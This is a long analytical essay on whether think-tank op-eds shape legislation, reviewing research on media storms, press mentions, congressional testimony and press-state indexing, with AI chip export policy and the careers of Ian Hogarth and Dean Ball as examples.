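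The word "cause" in the test's name has misled people. A weather forecast doesn't make it rain, but it Granger-causes rain because yesterday's forecast and yesterday's weather together predict today's weather better than yesterday's weather alone.

Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, conclude that the way news frames a subject is a cause of legislation, which is much more than their test allows. They collected nearly 100,000 articles on about fifty subjects from The New York Times and The Guardian, and looked for "prenatal periods", years in which a subject had both many articles and unusually similar ones. About 42 per cent of the federal laws they considered followed such a period. Their Granger tests across the subjects gave a median F of 5.63, against a threshold of 4.45.

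Their main example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Articles on children's privacy doubled between 1995 and 1999, and the authors present the law as the result. But Congress passed it in 1998, so part of the increase came afterwards, and some of it was probably about the law. This problem is hard to avoid with yearly data. If an article appears in March and a bill passes in October, yearly data don't show which came first.

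Monthly or daily data would solve that problem but leave others. A regulator's investigation could produce both the articles and the bill. Reporters also write about bills they expect to pass, and then the coming law causes the coverage that precedes it. The 42 per cent figure means little without knowing how common prenatal periods are. If four years in ten qualified, about 40 per cent of laws would follow one by chance, and most of the laws did not follow one at all. Sheshadri and colleagues have shown at best that surges of similar news are a useful early sign of legislation.

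### An experiment with real news outlets

Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random when articles appear. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this with working journalists in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, after about three years of negotiations and trial runs.

The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate, jobs or education. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each prepared an article. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in the area. They flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in, and used the other week as the comparison. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and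 March 2016.

Each trial added only about three articles. Participating outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the others. Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 per cent on the first day. Over the week, King and colleagues counted 13,166 extra posts, which they express as a rise of 62.7 per cent, but that figure compares the whole week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume. Compared with a normal week, the rise was 10.4 per cent, which is still a lot for three articles in outlets of this size. The effect had faded to about nothing by the sixth day.

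The extra posts came from more people, rather than from the same people posting more often, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The balance of opinion also moved by about 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. However, the experiment was too small to measure this shift precisely, and the result was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled five or six days.

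Because the coin decided the timing, the articles can't have been timed to follow a conversation already under way. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers kept adding trials until their results passed the usual test of significance, and by their own rough calculation, plausible effects range from about zero to about double their estimate. The participants included The Nation, Ms. Magazine, Truthout and The Progressive, so the sample leaned heavily to the left. None of the eleven areas was technology, and Twitter in 2015 differed from its successor, X.

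Posts about the articles' specific subjects rose by only about 570, and nearly all of the extra conversation was about the general area. A think tank that arranged three articles on location checks might therefore get people talking about China and chips, but not about location checks. That would suit an organisation trying to draw attention to a problem better than one promoting a particular solution.

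King and colleagues measured public discussion in all 35 trials. They did not measure whether any legislator noticed it, held a hearing or changed a bill. They argue that officials respond when many people speak up at once, which is plausible, but they did not test this assumption.

A later set of experiments suggests that news changes people's knowledge more easily than their political views. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. About 15,000 participants read true or false versions of the stories. The version they read had a large effect on their factual knowledge but, at least in the short term, almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences. These were news reports, which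 do not argue for a policy as an op-ed does. But the result fits the agenda-setting view well, because that view does not require the press to change anyone's mind about a remedy.

### Votes on days when nobody is watching

*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) studies votes, which are closer to decisions than hearings and conversation are. It begins with a remark by Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, that "the political calculus is quite simple" when a donor cares deeply about a bill and nobody in the member's district will ever hear of it.

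Testing this requires knowing, for each vote, what constituents wanted, what donors wanted, and whether the press was paying attention. The researchers covered 217,181 individual votes in 666 House of Representatives roll calls on final passage from 2005 to 2018.

To measure what constituents wanted, the researchers looked at people in the district who had donated to any political campaign, and linked them through their employers or causes to groups that had taken a public position on the bill. If more than 62.5 per cent of the donors with a stake were on one side, they treated that side as the district's position. To measure donor pressure, they added up what the member had received in the previous two-year election cycle from the political committees of groups on the opposite side.

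To find days when politics received little attention, the researchers used the deadliest natural disasters, industrial and transport accidents, terrorist attacks and mass shootings in the United States. They confirmed that television and newspapers covered national politics less at these times. On 17 June 2015, for example, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and the next day the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices. Sixty-three of the votes fell on such days. The researchers excluded bills related to the disaster.

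Members voted with their district's position 74 per cent of the time. An extra $11,000 from groups opposed to that position was associated with an 8.3-percentage-point fall in the chance of doing so on an ordinary day, and a 20.8-point fall when a disaster was dominating the news. Money from groups that agreed with the district showed no such change, as one would expect if members took advantage of the distraction only when they had something to hide.

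Party leaders also seem to have used the distraction. When control of the government was split between parties, the majority was more likely just after a disaster to bring up bills that its members' donors liked and their districts opposed, and to finish them the same day.

The 8.3 points are not the effect of money, since groups give to members who already agree with them. The increase on distracted days is harder to explain this way, because donors cannot time their gifts to an unforeseen shooting. But a disaster may also distract members and their staff, who then rely on lobbyists' advice in their haste. Campaign donors are also richer than their neighbours, although Balles and colleagues found that their measure of local opinion agreed well with election surveys and the results of Californian ballot measures.

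This is the best evidence that press attention affects decisions as well as agendas, but it covers only decisions where a member's donors and district disagree. Such conflicts are fairly unusual. Members got more money from groups opposing their district than from groups agreeing with it in only 7.5 per cent of cases. The study also measured attention to politics in general rather than coverage of each bill, and other researchers have found that the effect of coverage varies by issue or that attention can slow a bill down. The result is less useful to a think tank hoping to pass a bill than to one hoping to stop a company from quietly getting its way.

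### What starts a storm

A think tank that accepted all this would want to know how to start a media storm. The main attempt to find out is *Catching Fire in the News* (Cambridge, 2026). Amber Boydstun, who also co-wrote the hearings study, wrote it with Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith. According to UC Davis, they assembled 43 pairs of similar events in which one had set off a storm and the other had not.

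They found that in every pair, the storm had three ingredients, which they call heat, fuel and oxygen, and the other event lacked at least one. Heat is how dramatic the event is. Fuel is the state of public debate beforehand, including recent stories that make the new one seem familiar or urgent. Oxygen is room in the news and attention from politicians, activists and people on social media.

One pair is the young activists Greta Thunberg and Mari Copeny, who wrote to President Obama at age eight about the poisoned water in Flint, Michigan. News coverage of Thunberg peaked at 144 stories in a week in 2019, while coverage of Copeny peaked at seven in 2016. Thunberg criticised world leaders to their faces, on camera, when young people were already marching about other causes, and those leaders then repeated her message. Copeny had no viral video, her city's problem looked local, and the attention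 Obama brought to Flint went mostly to the water rather than to her.

The three ingredients are more useful for thinking about past storms than for predicting new ones. The researchers judged how much heat, fuel and oxygen each event had after they knew which had become storms, and they admit that the ratings are subjective. Thunberg's fame, for example, is easy to see as inevitable in hindsight. Boydstun and her co-authors consider storms largely unpredictable.

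Media storms may also have become harder to sustain. Boydstun says there has been so much major news since January 2025 that little attention is left for any one story. When federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a storm followed, but news outlets soon moved on. By contrast, after the 2020 storm over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, 29 states passed at least some policing reforms. Protests on a scale rarely seen in America accompanied that storm, so the reforms cannot be credited to press coverage alone.

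### One op-ed is not a storm

None of this evidence is specifically about op-eds. The hearings study counted front-page news, which doesn't include op-eds. A media storm took about eleven front-page stories in a single newspaper in a week. The Cato Institute published about eighteen op-eds a week in 2015, but spread them across every subject it works on and outlets of all sizes. The treatment in the King experiment was small enough for a think tank to imitate, but it still needed several outlets to publish on one subject at the same time. A single article on location checks will probably not lead to a hearing.

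Defenders of op-eds can reasonably reply that an article matters once a media storm has begun, even if it rarely starts one. Readers can see from a shocking event that something is wrong, but not why it happened or what Congress should do. Reporters who must find a new angle every day for two weeks start calling people they would normally ignore, and editors want pieces that explain the story. During several storms over the death penalty in the 1990s, coverage moved from crime and punishment towards the risk of executing innocent people. Lawyers and campaigners had been making that argument before most reporters took it up.

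On this account, an op-ed is best written before the event that makes it newsworthy. Media storms usually peak within a few days, which is less time than many newspapers take to consider a submission, while a hearing takes weeks to arrange. A chip researcher with a finished draft can submit it on the second day of a smuggling scandal, when editors want it, and have it in print before committee staff draw up a witness list. Articles published in quiet months also help, by adding what the book calls fuel. Chris McGuire's many media appearances during the Nvidia allegations show how quickly demand can rise for someone who already has a remedy to offer.

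The reply is persuasive about timing, but the evidence on results is much weaker. Opponents of a remedy also publish during a media storm, as Milton Mueller did in the Nvidia case. Walgrave and colleagues show that Congress holds more hearings on a topic after heavy coverage, but their data do not record which remedies the witnesses proposed or whether any of those remedies had appeared in print first. To test the reply properly, someone would have to list the remedies that op-eds proposed before a storm, compare them with the bills that members introduced afterwards, and exclude every bill whose sponsor had already drafted it.

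## The view that publication mainly builds reputation and access

People who hold the second view think an op-ed usually changes nothing in Congress but can still do a lot for its author. Publishing makes a researcher better known, and officials are more willing to take a call from someone they have heard of. If the researcher's ideas affect policy at all, they will probably do so months or years later, through a meeting or a government job.

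The political scientist Donald Abelson made the sceptical half of this argument in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, a book on American and Canadian think tanks first published in 2002. He found that some think tanks had played an important part in policy debates, but that press coverage was often a poor guide to how much they had mattered. Reporters quote think tanks every day, and think tank directors claim a lot of influence. "That public visibility does not translate into influence," Abelson said in a statement from the University of Western Ontario, where he taught. Officials do follow think tanks, and the Canadian embassy in Washington even distributed a publication called Think Tank Watch. But diplomats can read a paper to learn what people in Washington are thinking without meaning to act on it.

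The sociologist Thomas Medvetz offers a reason think tanks pursue visibility anyway. His *Think Tanks in America* (2012) places them between the media, politics, universities and business, which supplies much of the money. In *Predators and Principles*, Bland (2020) summarises his argument that a think tank does best in the middle, with some standing in all four.

A good reputation in academia, the press, philanthropy or government helps a person earn one in the others. The chip researcher's doctorate may persuade an editor to run an op-ed on location checks. The op-ed impresses a donor, who funds a second report, and a congressional aide who has seen the researcher's name in print agrees to a meeting. The researcher can then tell the editor that Congress is asking for advice, even if nobody along the way has changed their mind about location checks.

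### When visibility costs credibility

Too much publicity can also lose a think tank the respect it wants. American think tanks multiplied more than fourfold between the 1970s and the early 2000s, but the political scientist Andrew Rich argues in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that their influence did not grow in proportion. He interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the organisations that use or fund their work, surveyed congressional staff and journalists, and studied experts' role in debates on health care, telecommunications and tax cuts. He concluded that officials came to trust experts in general less because many think tanks, especially newer ones, had known ideological leanings and chased publicity so hard.

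If Rich is right, careful think tanks bear some of the harm caused by noisy ones. Each organisation then has a reason to keep seeking attention, even though all would be better off if they all sought less.

An official may want a timely brief from a think tank rather than an article. A brief that reaches one Senate office the day before a vote may be very useful, but it adds nothing to a count of press mentions. In 1971 Paul Weyrich, who worked for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), days after the Senate had voted on it. *Policy Influence* (Rich, 2009) reports that AEI had deliberately delayed the brief to avoid affecting the vote. Congress had recently investigated the AEI president's involvement in Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, and AEI was nervous about its charitable status.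 Weyrich and his friend Edwin Feulner were frustrated enough to help set up the Heritage Foundation, which made it a central aim to inform Congress before it voted.

### Counting mentions and invitations

Several researchers have tried to measure visibility and access by counting. In 2000 Rich and Kent Weaver published a study of how often six national newspapers mentioned 51 think tanks. The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* reports that the papers tended to use the same few sources. In five of the six, Brookings, Heritage and AEI were the top three and together received a third or more of the mentions. Think tanks based in Washington received from 69 per cent of mentions in The New York Times to 86 per cent in USA Today.

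Money also helped think tanks get press coverage. Heritage's 1996 budget of $24.2 million was eleven times that of the liberal Worldwatch Institute, and conservative think tanks got at least twice as many mentions as liberal ones in every newspaper. Among think tanks with the same revenue, those in Washington got nearly twice as many mentions as those elsewhere. Press counts therefore partly measure budget and location, which are not evidence of the quality of a think tank's ideas.

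Rich (2001), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media*, counted how often 66 think tanks appeared in congressional testimony as well as in three national newspapers between 1991 and 1995, and examined how Congress and the papers had used them. Think tanks in Washington, and those with no identifiable ideology, had some advantage overall. Those with a reputation for credibility got more attention, and more substantive attention, because congressional staff and reporters slightly favoured them when they wanted guidance on an issue. When they wanted to build support for an idea, in staged hearings or on editorial pages, they relied more on ideological think tanks that marketed themselves heavily.

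On this view, the number of op-eds someone has published is a poor measure of their standing. An op-ed may mean that editors see its author as an advocate, and a researcher whom reporters call for explanations may have more standing despite having fewer publications.

*Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner, 2017) distinguishes between members of Congress citing think tanks in floor speeches and calling them to testify. The study covers 133 organisations. Lerner placed each one on a left-right scale by averaging scores based on the personal political donations of its directors, about 65 per cent of whom could be identified across the study. Earlier scores were based on which members of Congress cited a think tank, so they could not be used to predict citations.

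Lerner expected citations in speeches and invitations to testify to favour different think tanks. A member who cites a think tank in a speech is usually backing up a position already taken, and a strongly ideological source does that well. A witness has to look like an expert who reached a conclusion by legitimate means. Both expectations proved right. More extreme think tanks were cited more, and more moderate ones received more invitations to testify. A chip researcher named in a senator's speech has therefore probably helped support a position the senator already held, which has some value but is a weaker sign of access than an invitation to testify.

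Bland's study is the most direct comparison of press coverage with access. It covers 35 think tanks during the Congress that sat from January 2017 to January 2019. Bland counted 431 mentions of them in the print editions of The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and 321 appearances before congressional committees. He excluded one organisation, Human Rights Watch, as an outlier. The table gives the correlation of several measures with the number of appearances, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

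| Measure | Correlation with appearances before Congress |
|---|---|
| Mentions in The Wall Street Journal | 0.75 |
| Mentions in all three newspapers | 0.74 |
| Tweets per month | 0.67 |
| Mentions in The New York Times | 0.66 |
| Mentions in The Washington Post | 0.63 |
| Budget over two years | 0.47 |
| Office in Washington | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.74 is high for this kind of research. Press mentions statistically account for about 55 per cent of the variation in how often think tanks testified. Budgets explain little of the correlation. A rough calculation from Bland's figures puts it at about 0.71 among think tanks with similar budgets.

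Bland counted mentions and testimony over the same two years, so the counts do not show which came first. A committee may have invited witnesses it had read about, or reporters may have quoted people who had just testified. A good reputation could also lead to both, which would fit Rich's finding that credible think tanks did well with both staff and reporters.

Three organisations (Heritage, AEI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies) gave more than a third of the testimony, and a few very large think tanks can push up a correlation across a small sample. Bland also built a model from Twitter activity, Twitter followers and mentions in The Wall Street Journal, which accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in testimony. But he chose those measures partly because they had correlated best in the same data, which makes the model look better than it would on data from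 a new Congress. His Twitter counts also run to March 2020, more than a year after that Congress ended. The study is solid evidence that visible think tanks testify more, but much weaker evidence that a think tank could get more invitations by becoming more visible.

### Why testimony is a poor measure of influence

Researchers use testimony because it leaves a public record and committees have to choose their witnesses. That choice often reflects who runs the committee. The majority party sets the schedule, and Republicans controlled both chambers in the Congress that Bland studied, so a conservative think tank could have gained invitations after the 2016 election without persuading any members.

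Lerner theorizes that experts at hearings mostly cancel each other out. Each party calls witnesses who support its position, so any one witness's testimony rarely affects whether a bill passes or what it contains. Neither party can stop calling experts, though, because the other would then look better informed. A think tank could therefore be indispensable to its party for years without ever changing a bill.

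Testimony is also a form of publicity, since reporters attend hearings and think tanks can post clips of their researchers testifying. So the correlation Bland finds between press mentions and testimony may partly be a correlation between two forms of visibility.

Counting hearings also misses most private contact. Bland lists advisory boards, studies that think tanks prepare for policymakers, and conferences that think tanks invite policymakers to attend. He suspects that influence may be greatest when a think tank scholar takes a government job, which a count of witnesses would not show.

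In the rest of the dissertation, Lerner used software to look for wording from hearings in the text of later bills, starting with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law. Researchers could do the same with testimony on AI chips. Matching language would be stronger evidence of influence than an invitation to testify, although a witness may be repeating a phrase that committee staff had already drafted.

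### Why funders and boards like press counts

Press counts are an even weaker measure of policy influence than testimony, but they are easy to compile, which helps explain why think tanks keep them. Each mention has a date, an outlet and a name. A change to an export rule, by contrast, may take years, several organisations will claim credit for it, and the official who made it may never say whose paper was useful.

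Directors and donors want to see something for their money in the meantime. Lerner describes board members as wealthy people interested in policy, and reasons that they would not stay unless they saw some return. Tax law probably also encourages charities to measure their work by press coverage. A charity that claims credit for passing a bill invites questions about how much it lobbied, whereas an ordinary op-ed does not count as lobbying.

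These tallies now include AI. The Council on Foreign Relations totals its publications in its annual report, and its website lists each of Chris McGuire's media appearances on chips. The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, can give a single quotation its own web page. *Matthew Lesh quoted in Sky News and Guido Fawkes* (2026) records the IEA policy director's reply to Rishi Sunak, who had said that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI. Lesh warned that "fear mongering" could damage a young industry. A donor could learn from the page that Lesh was in the news, but not whether any minister reconsidered their position.

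Some published figures come closer to measuring access, such as the Council's count of the members of Congress it briefed and Cato's count of the congressional staff in its fellowship programme. A board that cared about influence could ask for more figures like these, and then for a list of the offices that followed up with questions.

Rewarding mentions can also change how a think tank behaves. By Bland's count, the Economic Policy Institute posted about 215 tweets a month over the life of its account but about 639 a month between 2018 and 2020. Any organisation can choose to triple its output, and if its board treats the higher number as success, researchers will have a reason to comment on subjects they know little about. Rich thinks this sort of publicity has damaged experts' credibility.

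### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Individual careers can show more than totals, because researchers can sometimes find out what happened between an article and an appointment. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times about companies racing to build what he called "God-like" AI. He wrote that in the worst case it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". On 18 June the British government named him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which would research AI safety and report directly to the prime minister. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) mentions the essay and the appointment in consecutive sentences, and a reader could easily conclude that the essay led to the appointment.

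The UK government's announcement of the appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, does not mention the essay. It instead cites the *State of AI* report that Hogarth had co-written every year since 2018, a visiting professorship, the businesses he had founded, and his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector". Sunak, then prime minister, called him "one of the leading figures in UK tech".

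Official announcements do not fully explain anyone's motives. The taskforce needed AI companies to give it access to their models, so ministers had good reason not to draw attention to an essay that attacked those companies for racing. The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job. In March the government's white paper on AI had mentioned existential risk only briefly, as high in impact and low in probability, but by June ministers were looking for someone to lead a safety programme. Hogarth had just shown that he took the danger seriously and could explain it to a large audience.

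But the essay probably did not create the job. The government committed the taskforce's first £100 million in April, the same month the essay came out, so officials must have been planning it for some time. Before the essay, Hogarth had also invested in more than 50 AI companies and knew many of the people the taskforce would have to deal with.

The announcement does give publishing some credit, but for an annual report that people in the industry use for reference. Such a report is closer than a dramatic newspaper essay to what Rich found congressional staff relying on. It also took Hogarth five years to build a reputation for that work.

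Hogarth had warned about superintelligence in his essay, but once in office he told TIME that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI tools that help with cyberattacks or with designing dangerous pathogens.

### Dean Ball and the White House

Dean Ball's career is better evidence for the second view, because he had little standing in AI policy before he started writing about it. He had spent about ten years at think tanks, working largely on state and local policy and later in management. On 9 January 2024 he launched Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, and took a large pay cut to do it. By 19 December he had published 58 posts, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Down, Many To Go* (2024).

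Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, thinks Ball's profile first rose because he criticized SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Ball then received invitations to events and a fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He also co-wrote an article on making AI companies more transparent.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball recounts that he published a post called "Here's What I Think We Should Do" within about two weeks of Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. It did reasonably well, and some people he knew to be joining the administration got in touch. Through what he calls "a lot of different social interactions", he then met Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios asked if he would like to join the government, and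 Ball said yes. He says he never actively sought a job there.

The paperwork to hire him took several months. Congress sets the office's small budget, so many of its staff are on loan from other agencies, universities or charities, and someone had to find a way to employ him. He started in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and announced on 11 August that he had left. While there, he led the drafting of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy.

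This is Ball's own account of a decision other people made. In his resignation post, Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, he writes that Kratsios asked him to join and lead the drafting, but Kratsios's reasons are harder to establish. OpenAI was a little more forthcoming when it hired him. Ball had returned to the Foundation for American Innovation after the White House, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on its policy and internal governance. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, praised him in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) for having "spent a lot of time thinking seriously about the biggest questions". Kwon did not mention the newsletter, but anyone outside Ball's circle would have learned about that thinking mostly by reading it.

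Ball's success is weaker evidence of what op-eds can achieve than it may seem. He made his name with Hyperdimensional, a newsletter he published himself, so he needed no editor's approval and had no word limit or waiting time. His pieces in other outlets served as credentials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball* (2025), a staff profile, lists National Affairs, Lawfare, The Hill and several other outlets that had published him. An official who had never read Hyperdimensional could see from the list that a number of editors had thought his work worth publishing.

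### Access as delayed influence

A weakness of the second view is that access matters little to a think tank unless somebody eventually uses it. If Ball's newsletter got him into the White House and he then drafted national policy, the newsletter influenced policy. That influence took longer than an op-ed's would on a pending bill, and a study of effects in the following month would have missed it.

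Ball's account of working in government strengthens this objection. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he recalls having as little as twenty minutes to think through a complicated question. He advises people to work out their ideas before taking a policy job, because they will have no time to do so afterwards. If his experience is typical, many of the ideas new officials bring to government are ones they had already worked out as writers. Publishing would also have exposed those ideas to criticism, which Ball says he missed once he was in government.

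Still, an appointee cannot simply turn his published views into policy. Ball insists that a White House adviser's job is to carry out the president's vision, and that staff who think they know better do not get far. Officials also tend to hire people they already agree with. Ball was asked to write a plan, so the administration had evidently already decided to have one. His influence was the difference between that plan and the one another sympathetic drafter would have written. That difference may be large, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes him as the primary staff drafter, but nobody can tell from the finished document.

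Publishing op-eds also very rarely leads to a job as a White House AI adviser. Cato's scholars alone have published hundreds of op-eds in a single year, while the White House employs only a few AI advisers at a time. Most authors get something smaller, such as a meeting or a place on a panel. These may add up, and some surveys suggest that officials give more weight to scholars they have heard of. But a think tank cannot reasonably assume that every meeting will eventually lead to influence.

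Ball left the White House because he thought someone else would be better at carrying out the plan, and because he wanted to try out ideas that an official there cannot float in public. Conservatives were still making up their minds about AI, and he believed he could do more to shape their thinking from outside. He gave up the kind of access that the second view treats as the main reward of publishing, and went back to writing because he expected the writing itself to have an effect. He may have been wrong about that, and within a year he had joined a company. But he had worked both inside and outside government, and his choice is some evidence against the idea that publication is only a way to gain access.

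The objection is right about a small number of people. In those cases, a think tank should judge its publishing partly by where its researchers go next and what they do there, which may take five or ten years to become clear.

### Publishing or connections

None of this settles whether people like Ball and Hogarth got their jobs because of what they wrote or whom they knew. Many people reach similar positions by other routes. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) profiles a White House AI adviser who came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Britain, Clarke's *Matt Clifford* (2025) describes how Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford, an investor, an early demonstration of ChatGPT on his laptop after a meeting of Clifford's company in the summer of 2022. Clifford later advised the prime minister on AI.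 When Lord Vallance became chair of a newer AI taskforce, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* emphasised his scientific, technical and public-sector experience.

These cases show that publishing commentary is not necessary, but it could still be useful. Hogarth, for example, may have needed both his connections and a timely essay.

The most useful fact about any one appointment would be the date of first contact. An article would deserve a good deal of credit if the official's emails and calendar showed no sign of its author until the week after it came out, and less if the two had been meeting socially for years. Ball's case falls between the two. The approaches came after his post, but at least some came from people he already knew of, and an introduction through acquaintances led to the offer.

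Publishing can create connections, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Many of the people Ball knew in AI policy by late 2024 had presumably met him because of the newsletter. A fair test would count only the ties an author had before starting to write. By that test, Ball looks more like someone who gained access by publishing, and Hogarth more like someone whose existing connections would have put him on the list anyway.

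To go beyond single cases, a researcher could list everyone who wrote regularly about AI policy in 2024, record their earlier employers, co-authors and political work, and see who had a government post two years later. The list would also need people with similar backgrounds who published nothing. If writers got posts no more often than non-writers with the same connections, the claim that publishing helps people get posts would look weak. Even with this comparison, ambitious people may be more likely both to write and to seek office, and a record of their former employers would not show that.

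Every outlet rejects some articles that it nearly accepted, and the people who wrote them are probably much like those whose articles were narrowly accepted. A researcher with access to outlets' submission records could therefore compare the two groups' later careers, and any large difference would be hard to attribute to ambition or connections. But the comparison would need a large sample. If 1 per cent of the narrowly rejected authors went on to a government post, and publication doubled that share to 2 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 authors in each group, so several outlets would probably have to share many years of records.

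## The view that officials lead and the press follows

When an op-ed appears a few weeks before a hearing or a new rule, people who hold the third view suspect that officials were already arguing about the matter. On their account, reporters noticed the argument, and an editor wanted an op-ed because it was in the news. They think the decision would probably have been the same without the article.

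### How officials set the range of opinion

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that journalists "index" their coverage to the debate within government; that is, they tend to report the range of views officials have already voiced. Bennett meant indexing to cover opinion pages as well as news.

Reporters get most of their daily news from officials, who are easy to reach and usually have something to announce. Reporters also have to decide quickly which opinions deserve space, without seeming to take sides. A safe rule is to treat the range of views among powerful officials as the range of reasonable opinion. Outsiders get quoted or published if their views fall within that range. Otherwise, they mostly get into the news by protesting or breaking the law, which rarely makes their views look respectable.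 When officials stop disagreeing, the range narrows and outside critics lose their place in the coverage, even if most of the public agrees with them.

This can happen even when journalists aren't timid or biased. Many would defend the practice as democratic, since voters elect officials but not reporters. Bennett once complained to Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, that the network had virtually dropped El Salvador once Congress agreed on a policy there. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

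Bennett tested the idea on American funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. He examined 2,148 items on Nicaragua in The New York Times from January 1983 to mid-October 1986 and recorded each opinion about the policy. Of 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from people or bodies in the US government. He then split the period into 17 intervals, most of which ended with a vote or other action in Congress. For each interval, he compared opposition in Congress, as the news pages reported it, with opposition in editorials and op-eds. The correlation was 0.76, or 0.63 if he subtracted the opinion articles that supported the policy.

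The most telling interval was the spring of 1986, when the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable House members of being soft on communism, and the House approved military aid it had repeatedly refused. Congressional opposition fell from 19 per cent of the opinions in the news to 5 per cent. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls had consistently shown a majority against the policy. Three of the paper's regular columnists kept attacking the policy, so the drop came from the paper's editorials and from articles by outside authors, the kind of article think tanks try to place.

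Bennett measured opposition in Congress by counting it in the Times's news pages, so he was comparing two parts of the same newspaper. If its editors had come to favor the policy, both parts would have changed. Seventeen intervals on a single foreign-policy question are also a small sample for a general theory. The timing does support him, though, because White House pressure, rather than anything in print, seems to have changed the votes.

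Bennett expected indexing to be most consistent on military, foreign and trade policy, and AI chip exports involve all three. The White House and many members of Congress disagreed about selling the H200 to China, so newspapers could readily publish op-eds on both sides. An op-ed proposing location checks on chips is easier to publish once a senator has taken up the idea. Readers may then think the op-ed started a debate that was already under way.

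### Why studies of press influence disagree

Studies of the press's influence on politicians have produced conflicting results. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of ordinary political times. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any.

Walgrave and Van Aelst's main explanation for the mixed findings is that researchers measured different things. Studies that found strong effects had looked at what the two call symbolic agendas, such as the subjects a president raises in speeches and press briefings, while studies of substantial agendas, such as laws and budgets, found much weaker effects. A president can respond to coverage of chatbots by mentioning them at a press briefing, which takes little effort and may lead to nothing. Walgrave and Van Aelst put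 debates and hearings at the symbolic end too. By that standard, the later finding that congressional hearings follow front-page coverage is only weak evidence that coverage influences laws.

Two older studies in their review support the third view directly. Jack Walker found in 1977 that The New York Times had followed the Senate's work on three safety laws rather than leading it. John Kingdon, who interviewed Washington insiders for a 1984 book, found that clear examples of press influence were fairly rare. He thought journalists mostly reported what was already going on in government. They also preferred dramatic stories, which tend to come at the end of policymaking, when there is less left to influence.

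Walgrave and Van Aelst set out the conditions under which they would expect the press to matter more or less.

| Condition | Stronger press influence | Weaker press influence |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | New, and hard for politicians to observe for themselves | Long-standing, or part of everyday experience |
| Trigger | A spectacular event | A gradual trend |
| Responsibility | One body is clearly in charge | Several bodies share it |
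| Coverage | Negative, and clear about the problem and its solution | Hedged, with no obvious solution |
| Outlets | Respected outlets run the same story in the same way for some time | Scattered, short-lived stories |
| Official | Opposition members, generalists, powerful presidents | Coalition governments, specialists |
| Response | A speech, a question or a hearing | A law or a budget |
| Timing | Ordinary political times | Election campaigns |

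The last row concerns campaigns, when parties hold daily briefings and stage events for the press, so reporters have more party material to follow and less room to raise subjects of their own. Several of the other conditions come from research on ordinary voters, and Walgrave and Van Aelst call their theory preliminary.

### Chatbots and model evaluations

A story about a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice meets most of the conditions for strong press influence. It has an event and a victim, every outlet can tell it in much the same way, and few politicians have a settled position to defend. Anyone can understand a remedy such as an age check. Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect a quick symbolic response, perhaps a senator's angry letter to the company or a hearing with its chief executive. A law would take longer, giving companies, party leaders and committee staff time to shape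 it.

Rules on model evaluation, which would require companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, meet fewer of the conditions. Disputes about which tests should count, or who should run them, seldom have a victim. Several agencies could claim responsibility for the issue, and an accurate article needs many caveats. The officials who handle these rules are mostly specialists, who tend to pay less attention to general news. An accident during testing can give reporters an event to cover, but they are then more likely to write about the accident than about the rules for the next test.

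On balance, the third view should fit evaluation rules better than child safety, because officials, companies and researchers can settle most of the technical details before any newspaper covers them. Some of the conditions still favour an author who writes about evaluations. The subject is new, and most legislators could not spot a bad test by themselves, so a clear article might influence them more than one on a familiar subject such as taxes.

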